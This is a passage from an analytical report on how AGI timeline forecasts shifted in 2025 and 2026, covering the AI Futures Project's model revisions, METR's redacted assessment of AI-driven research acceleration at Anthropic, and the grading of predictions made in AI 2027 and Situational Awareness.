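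The biggest change concerns diminishing returns. The April model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled a laboratory's research output, its algorithms would improve twice as fast from then on. Suppose a laboratory would need twelve months to double the efficiency of its algorithms, but AI doubles its research output. In the April model, that doubling and every later one would take six months. If each doubling instead takes 25% more work than the last, the first four take 6, 7.5, 9.4 and 11.7 months, and the laboratory is almost back to its old pace.

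The new model also includes the computing power needed for experiments, while the April one counted only researchers' labour.

With all of Lifland's inputs set to their median values, the April time-horizon model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicts one in December 2031. The April model's published date of August 2027 was the median of thousands of runs with varying inputs. The project breaks down the roughly five-year difference as follows.

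| What changed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is automated | 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power | 1 year |
| Time horizons at 80% success grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years |
| Other revised inputs | 0.4 years |

New measurements of AI therefore account for about 0.6 of the five years, or an eighth of the shift. The year added for slower growth in computing power and staff may partly reflect news about the industry, but counting all of it as new evidence raises the share to only about a third. The 0.6 years could also be too high, since it ignores Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% success. Most of the shift came from changes in how the forecasters reasoned about facts available in April, and they had already found some of the same faults in that summer's corrections.

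The new model is more carefully built, but its date is not much more certain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model, against eight in the simpler alternative, and objects that changing just one, which sets whether doublings get easier or harder, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found something similar with his own inputs. When he assumed that doublings stayed equally long instead of shortening, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed the faster doublings of the previous two years, it was 2030.

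Both men adjusted the model's results. Lifland moved his date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He then placed AGI a year and a half earlier than the model's date, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip manufacturing and the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept the median but widened the range. The model conflicted with his intuition that full coding automation could not be more than five years away, and he decided that his intuition was probably wrong. He still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two late.

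### The name and the newspapers

By November Kokotajlo was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", though his best-known work still had 2027 in its title. One critic on LessWrong complained that the team had gained short-term attention by giving up credibility it would need when 2027 came, and that this had hurt more cooperative people. A defender replied that no other title would have attracted as many readers and that this one summed up the scenario neatly.

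Kokotajlo said he had liked how the title echoed his successful 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". The team had considered the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but even then the web address would have included 2027. Others warned that people would treat any change of date as a retreat. Kokotajlo shared the worry but thought that renaming the scenario would be a lot of trouble just to repeat what the team had said from the start. He did not rule it out. He planned a post explaining the dates and a second scenario, "AI 2032", built around Lifland's median.

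The defender was probably right about the readers, but the critic had identified a real problem, because many people who see a title will never see a footnote about the mode. The team added its explanation to the foreword that month.

In January newspapers reported on the new model. *Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The AI Futures Project complained that *Inc*, *The Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that its members were once confident about 2027. It also complained that *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Mirror* had compared the old modal year with the new model's output, and that the *Post* had also compared that year with Kokotajlo's new median. Those four papers also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the default settings used Lifland's inputs.

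The size of the delay depends heavily on what one compares.

| Comparison | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: the story's date and the new model with Lifland's inputs | March 2027 | December 2031 | 4 years 9 months |
| Kokotajlo's AGI median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's AGI median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

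The first row mixes two statistics and two people. A reporter who attributed that delay to Kokotajlo would have reported nearly twice the actual change in his median. The project changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs and wrote to each publication. A project member said in the comments on the project's clarification that only one publication replied, and that it denied having made a mistake.

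### New evidence or a change of mood

Wiblin asks whether the whole shift was just a change in mood. Lifland attributes his changes to corrections, METR's trial and the new model, so mood mostly doesn't explain them. New evidence was not the main cause either, because the new model's later dates came mostly from better reasoning about facts that already held in April 2025, such as research getting harder as researchers use up the easy ideas.

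Greenblatt relied more on events. He had described what very fast progress would look like by August, and it had not happened. He lowered the odds of full automation by 2029 from one in three to a little under one in five and a half, which implies he considered the year's results about half as likely if full automation was coming by then as if it wasn't. That seems reasonable for a forecast that had failed its first test. METR's trial was also new evidence, though it involved 16 people using tools that companies soon replaced.

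The wider pessimism is harder to justify. Wiblin himself describes several of the arguments, including the one about continual learning, as long-standing worries that became more salient in the second half of the year. Another year without a solution is some evidence for later dates, but not enough to justify a delay of two or three years. The passing of time doesn't explain much either. If the invented forecaster, who gave AGI a 2% chance of arriving in 2025, rules out that year and changes nothing else, her median moves later by only about two months.

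Wiblin says forecasts ended up later than they had been before the reasoning models. This is true of Metaculus and of Kokotajlo, whose median had been 2027 in 2024, but not of Lifland, who had said 2035 in mid-2024 and was back there by January 2026. Not everyone moved later. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's clarification wrote that his median was still 2032 or 2033, and perhaps a year earlier than before, because AI had reached the standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad so cheaply.

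In December, Kokotajlo said he would move his forecast earlier again if time horizons and other benchmark scores kept rising at their recent pace, or if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He also wanted reliable measurements of how much AI was speeding up coding, and planned to re-estimate the model's inputs to fit them. He already had some private information that suggested an earlier date. He planned to review his forecast within three months and expected to move it earlier.

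## Forecasters move their dates earlier again (February to December 2026)

On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo published the review he had planned, in the first of three updates that the AI Futures Project released between April and November. Each update moved dates earlier, but not always for the same milestone. In April and August the forecasters mainly gave dates for the Automated Coder (AC), which takes over a company's coding. In November they gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also takes over the company's research, and for TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

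| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AC, median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC, median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC, median | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 | – | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

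A SAR needs research taste as well as coding ability, so it should not arrive before an AC. The November change was therefore larger than the dates alone suggest. In August Lifland gave even odds of an AC by January 2030, and he presumably expected a SAR later. In November he thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, at least two years earlier than his August forecast implied.

### April: faster doublings

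The AI Futures Project gave four main reasons for the April change. It had switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements, in which horizons grew faster. It had added three newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

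The first three reasons overlap, since the new version and the new models are largely why the doubling time fell. A shorter doubling time makes a large difference over a long extrapolation, as ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one. The fourth reason is a judgement about what an AC requires. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each, which could account for about a third of the change in Kokotajlo's AC date.

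Other measurements supported the faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published two weeks later, fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In 2025 forecasters had wondered whether the gains from those models were a one-time jump.

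The forecasters also looked at revenue, one of the tests Kokotajlo had set himself in December. By early February, nine months after its release, Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year.

The forecasters also gave a little weight to what they heard from researchers at AI companies. Some whom they respected were still predicting, in public and in private, that AI research would be automated sooner than the forecasters expected. The forecasters reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the predictions of those who did must be some evidence for it. The reasoning is sound, and they noted that many other company researchers expected later dates. But readers could not assess what the forecasters had heard in private.

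The project's TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier. That would put Kokotajlo's in mid-2029 and Lifland's in mid-2033, so neither man was predicting AGI for 2027 that spring.

### August: how much faster programmers work

By August the forecasters had become less happy relying on time horizons, because the horizon an AC needs and the shape of the trend were both so uncertain. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* they added two other ways to estimate when an AC will arrive. They preferred the one that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company.

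An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an AC would provide and D is the doubling time of the excess, then the wait for an AC is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028. The full model, which includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research, gave a date about five months earlier.

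The date depends heavily on what one believes about programmers in 2026. The table applies the same formula, again with an AC at 20.

| Uplift in August 2026 | AC date if the excess doubles every 5 months | AC date if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

Some evidence supports each row. METR's second experiment with programmers implied an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was probably too low. An internal Anthropic survey in April gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo also had a private estimate of 1.7 from Ryan Greenblatt, which covered all labour in AI research rather than coding alone.

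Anthropic's surveys also suggested very rapid growth. Reported uplift had gone from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the latest answers, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo made his forecast later by lengthening it again to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt growth was slower.

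Employees' reports of their own productivity are poor evidence, as METR's first trial had shown. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher argued that a fourfold uplift would literally mean Anthropic was as well off as it would be with no AI help but with every technical employee getting four hours of work done in each hour, including in meetings. The researcher thought this very unlikely, but would have radically shortened their timelines if persuaded of it. The disagreement was therefore more about how much Anthropic's staff were exaggerating than about what a true fourfold uplift would imply.

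The third method uses revenue. A leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points its models gained on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecasters extended this relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an AC. They had to guess that figure, and they assumed that revenue growth would soon slow.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. He and his colleagues acknowledged that they might unconsciously have picked numbers that confirmed their existing views. They had tried to choose their inputs before seeing the results, although Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results first.

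Some of the August change may also reflect a change in the question, because the project now stated that its dates assumed AI would develop as fast as technically feasible. Until then the forecasters had not settled whether to allow for a government slowdown, and some had left it out. They still disagreed, mostly about how late an AC might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an AC by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070.

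### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. It let METR check this claim. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training runs, computing power, staffing and spending on AI agents. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

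METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how many points a year Anthropic's best models gained before and after October 2025. A ratio of 2 would mean that the models now gained in one year what had previously taken two.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
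| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The evidence for acceleration relies heavily on systems outsiders have never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released. Mowshowitz pointed out in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Mythos had been a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models.

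The figure of 1.4 for all developers is awkward. METR suggested that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic had tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors had. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, some of its acceleration was catching up. METR might have overestimated the acceleration for reasons such as this one and the index's reliance on tasks that are easy to check. It also listed reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, such as signs that some growth rates had risen again very recently.

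METR then asked what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun increasing its training compute faster. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* said that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026.

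That 80% is the least certain number in the assessment. Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted them and rarely made research contributions on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, people using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If coding uplift were 12, Kokotajlo's August formula would put an AC only four months away. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one employee's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

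METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found none that seemed serious. But it was not confident about this either, because its view of these obstacles had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### From 2 to 1.7

The forecasters needed to know how much faster progress was because of AI, since that is the part that could feed on itself. In their 10 November update, Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7 times the historical pace. METR's two figures lead to about that number in either of the obvious ways. If AI supplies 80% of the extra progress, the pace due to AI is

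1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

If the causes multiply instead of adding, it is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Starting from the measured 1.9 instead of the rounded 2 gives 1.72 and 1.67. The result depends much more on the uncertainty in METR's inputs than on the choice of method. AI's part would be about 1.2 if the true acceleration were 1.3, and about 2.4 or 2.6 if it were 3. With the all-developers figure of 1.4, it would be about 1.3.

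Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold increase in what each employee gets done. Part of the usual progress comes from growing computing power, which AI had not sped up. If compute supplies half of the progress and better methods the other half, as in Aschenbrenner's yearly trends, methods have to improve 2.4 times as fast to bring the total to 1.7. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, so their own productivity must rise even more.

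Less than three months earlier, the forecasters' model had assigned a probability of under 4% to AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the earliest dates. Either something improbable had happened, the model was badly wrong, or METR's estimate was too high.

Forecasters can easily revise too much after a surprise like this. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 4% chance, and an investigation would support the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Among 1,000 such claims, investigations would support 32 of the 40 true ones and 96 of the 960 false ones, so a supported claim would have only a 25% chance of being true. These numbers are invented, and METR's record may justify better ones, but they show why someone who had fully trusted the August model should have been slow to accept 1.7 as fact.

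But the forecasters had good reason not to trust that model fully, and Lifland had always allowed for mistakes in it. METR's estimate was also in line with Anthropic's published figures for its total acceleration, at least 1.5 in September and 1.7 later. Lifland and his colleagues concluded that the model had been wrong, but could not settle on the cause.

### The November forecast

In the November update, all the forecasters now expected a SAR to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI down by much. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, their definition of AGI, would arrive before 2028. They said METR's assessment had influenced them most, and they described several ways to estimate a date from the new evidence.

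| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only singularity | During 2027 |
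| The August model, keeping only simulations that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

For the last method, the forecasters ran their existing model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. With Kokotajlo's inputs, this discarded more than 96% of the runs. AI improves unusually fast in the remaining runs, so they reach a SAR early. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the dates became later, because the speedup had grown less abruptly in the runs that met both conditions.

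Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they might be too cautious. But nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic, and several on what its employees say about themselves, so six methods could all be wrong for the same reason.

The authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but doubted that any would change the main conclusions. They had also been confident in April 2025, but corrections then moved one of their model's dates by more than two years.

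### Who was persuaded

Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated in 2020 that AGI was about thirty years away, was now at METR but had not worked on the Anthropic assessment. The day after it appeared, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed a warning threshold in its own safety policy. The company had set that threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic had told prospective shareholders only that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was also alarmed, and Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued in 2025 that models could not learn on the job, shortened his timelines.

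Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate, yet he was less surprised by METR's findings. He had already moved his dates and made only small changes in November. He was surprised, however, that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. He wrote that people inside the companies had been saying for months that their private information pointed to short timelines, and that others should have assumed METR would react to that information the same way.

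This was correct as a prediction about METR, but it is also an argument for trusting people because of what they have seen. Company insiders had been making such claims since at least early 2025, and some of the claims they made then turned out to be too early.

Others saw much less speed-up at the same companies. In September the writer Ramez Naam had asked "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" Using data on real work inside AI companies, he argued that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat while benchmark scores climbed. In November OpenAI itself reported only a small speed-up.

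This is a serious problem for applying METR's estimate to the whole industry. AECI mostly covers well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and METR said it was even less certain about broader work. A company's models could gain index points twice as fast without its researchers making discoveries twice as fast. The two companies may also really differ, or they may have measured different things. OpenAI was still aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, later than the AI Futures Project's date for a SAR, although the definitions differ.

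Larger groups of forecasters still gave dates decades after 2027 when last asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the median for superforecasters was 2047. The institute set a high bar for AGI, requiring an AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assumed that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of that was 80%, with arrival judged by whether most panellists would agree AGI existed. Someone who gave the median answers of 2050 and 80% would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

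On Metaculus in late July, the median on the stricter question was October 2032, about a year earlier than in January. The median on the easier question was August 2028, nearly two years later than in early 2025. Both the survey and these figures predate METR's assessment, so they can't show whether it would have persuaded people outside the AI safety community. But by the summer, when Kokotajlo gave even odds of an AC by November 2027, the wider forecasting public had not followed him.

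### Evidence behind closed doors

METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles and much of the reasoning behind the 80%. Under their agreement, METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say which findings depended on that material.

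This revived the worry that a small circle of people who know one another was basing its views on evidence nobody else could inspect. Brinsa (2026) complained in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. The social ties are easy to document. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, four days before Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own update. Kokotajlo had used a private estimate from Greenblatt in August. Lifland had given METR feedback on its first time-horizon paper, and his co-author Jurkovic had worked at METR. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both responded to METR within a week, but they were interpreting the same investigation and added no measurements of their own.

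METR conceded much of this in advance. It wrote that its redacted assessment did not make the evidence transparent to the public, who would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. It also disclosed that most, but not all, of the staff who had worked on the project agreed with the estimate of about 2. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although they give it free use of their models.

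METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its funding. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's evidence alone would not have convinced it that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed the company's warning line.

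METR also wrote that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore literally compatible with the estimate, but it would have led most readers to imagine a much lower number.

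Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might pay more for a company whose AI was speeding up its own research. But the same finding could invite regulation and would oblige the company to take further precautions under its own policy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Someone who fears a race to build AGI has some reason to accept this, though a company that only wanted to protect its business would say the same.

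McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to obtain the full METR assessment, by subpoena if necessary. Outsiders could test part of the assessment without either document if Anthropic releases the three models that made the trend look steeper. They could run the models on public benchmarks and see whether the scores are as high as METR was told.

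## What the record says about evidence and social influence

Outsiders can't yet test Anthropic's unreleased models, but they can check forecasters' predictions. By the end of 2026, several people had graded the predictions in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* that were tied to specific dates. The best-known forecasters had also revised their AGI dates often enough for others to ask whether they were responding sensibly to evidence, and why so many of them had changed direction at the same time.

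### The pace of AI 2027

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario's account of 2025 with what happened. For each numerical prediction they calculated a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
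|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software | 85% by mid-year, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench forecast looks the least accurate, since models made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the shortfall. Later that month, OpenAI reported that many of the problems models kept failing had tests that reject correct answers.

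The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen graded predictions were about computing power, which the forecasters consider a poorer guide to AGI than measures of what AI can do. They therefore averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave 58–66%. Weighting all fifteen equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

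Time horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. They had grown only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph the project had circulated.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, because the rapid events in the second half of the scenario depend on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the grade was so low mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. The AI Futures Project explained that METR had not yet published its trial with programmers at that time.

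For example, suppose someone thinks AI speeds up work by 20% and predicts 40% a year later, but the true figures are 5% and 23%. The speed-up has grown by 18 percentage points, nearly as much as predicted, but it is only 3 points above the assumed starting point, so the prediction gets a grade of 15%. The forecasters' defence is therefore fair about the rate of growth. The level of uplift is still about eight months behind schedule, because they thought AI's help at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for April.

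The forecasters raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% in July 2026 and to 70–90% in August. More data had come in, but they had also changed the list of predictions. In August they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed is reasonable, but some of the apparent catching up may come from the new list. The worst remaining miss was on how many Americans name technology as the country's biggest problem. Kokotajlo's team conceded that this perhaps shouldn't have counted, because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves.

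One can convert a pace of progress into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, which begins in April 2025, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |

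This assumes a constant pace. In February the forecasters expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. When they included this slowdown in their model, they got mid-2028 for the first event and mid-2030 for the second.

The forecasters graded themselves and chose what to measure and how to average it. But they published the spreadsheet and passed over two averages that would have made them look better. The written parts of the scenario are harder to grade. In the story, companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito. The forecasters counted this as correct because OpenAI launched an agent with an animation of it booking a trip. Such agents also struggled to find users, as they do in the story. The forecasters admitted that their account of how companies train a model's personality was an easy prediction because it was already true when they published it.

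*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), by an unaffiliated consultant in Hamburg, grades a longer list of 53 predictions. It counts 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 13 as "emerging", 9 as not yet testable and only 4 as behind. Yet its text describes most of the predictions about AI's abilities as running late, so many of those must be counted as "emerging". Predictions about security did better. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before the AI in the story develops comparable skills. The tracker isn't a fully independent check, because its creator uses the forecasters' own grading as one of his reference points.

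### Guessing next year's scores

*AI 2027* shows how one small team's forecasts turned out. Respondents to AI Digest's survey, the nearest thing to a sample of the AI safety community, forecast the best scores that AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, working with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, also graded their forecasts.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
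|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five median forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was badly wrong. Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so people had a fairly good sense of their own uncertainty. They did worse on AI companies' revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the result and most people guessed far too low.

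The median forecast was too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, whereas a group that talks itself into ever more excitement should overestimate progress. The respondents did overestimate how worried other people would become. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. People who talk mostly to others who worry about AI could easily make that mistake.

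Respondents who expected AGI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people with later dates. They were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be luck. On the survey's accuracy scale, where higher was better and individual results ran from about −6 to 2, people with later dates averaged +0.059 on the benchmark questions and those who expected AGI by 2030 averaged −0.014. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time. The comparison could have missed a real difference in skill, because it covers five questions from one year and a strong new model would raise several of the benchmark scores at once. But it gives no reason to trust either group's AGI date over the other's.

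### Situational Awareness after two years

Several reviews have graded the predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay. The most systematic, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), judges three major predictions to be on track, one wrong, two open and two not yet gradable. Harris's *How did Leopold do* (March 2026) examines a wider range of claims. The table combines their findings with a few from *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026).

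| Claim in June 2024 | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI will outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | About 83% on GDPval, a test of office work | On track |
| Effective compute will grow about tenfold a year | A June 2025 audit roughly supported the trend | On track |
| Spending on AI infrastructure will rise enormously | It rose faster than he projected | Ahead |
| AI will soon master GPQA, the difficult science questions | The best score went from 60% to 94% in about two years | Correct |
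| AI revenue will reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | At most $60 billion in March 2026 | Behind at that date |
| Open-source models will fall away | They trail the best private models by 3 to 6 months | Wrong, but disputed |
| The US government will run an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | No such project by mid-2026 | Open |
| AI will do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Strong at coding, not yet shown to do research alone | Open |

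The revenue verdict could quickly become outdated, since the companies' sales were growing several-fold a year. The verdict on open-source models depends on how one reads the essay. A commenter under the scorecard objected that these models were still far behind the frontier and that investors clearly thought the private ones were worth protecting. The scorecard's creator replied that a lead of a few months only delays a rival country from getting the technology, but agreed that the prediction wasn't hugely wrong.

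Both the scorecard and Harris disclose that they relied heavily on Claude to gather and assess evidence. Anthropic, which makes Claude, would benefit if people believed the essay, so grading the essay by hand would be a useful check. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also discounts some of the successes, because anyone who read chip analysts and investor presentations in 2024 could have worked out most of them.

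The essay was much less accurate on politics. Aschenbrenner wanted the leading laboratories to merge into a national project, Congress to spend trillions, and democracies to form a coalition. By May 2026 none of this had happened, and the US had loosened its chip export controls, which he had expected it to tighten. His accurate predictions mostly extended trends he could already measure. His date for AGI is based on such trends too, but also on a judgement about which abilities would follow from them.

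AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), written after a reading group spent ten weeks on Aschenbrenner's essay, raises a difficulty in grading his 2027 date. Larger base models had disappointed since 2024, and most of the improvement had come from what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling. If AI becomes able to do a researcher's job in 2027 mainly because of unhobbling, his date will be correct, but the straight line that persuaded so many readers will have contributed less than they thought.

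### What the scores leave open

Someone who forecasts benchmarks well in 2025 can still be wrong about AGI in 2027. The main reason, given in Second Thoughts, is that people who expect an explosion of progress and people who expect a long, complicated transition make similar predictions until AI is already very powerful. Lifland objected that there would be evidence before then, though people would have to look for it and interpret it carefully, and the newsletter softened its wording to say that the predictions do not diverge "much".

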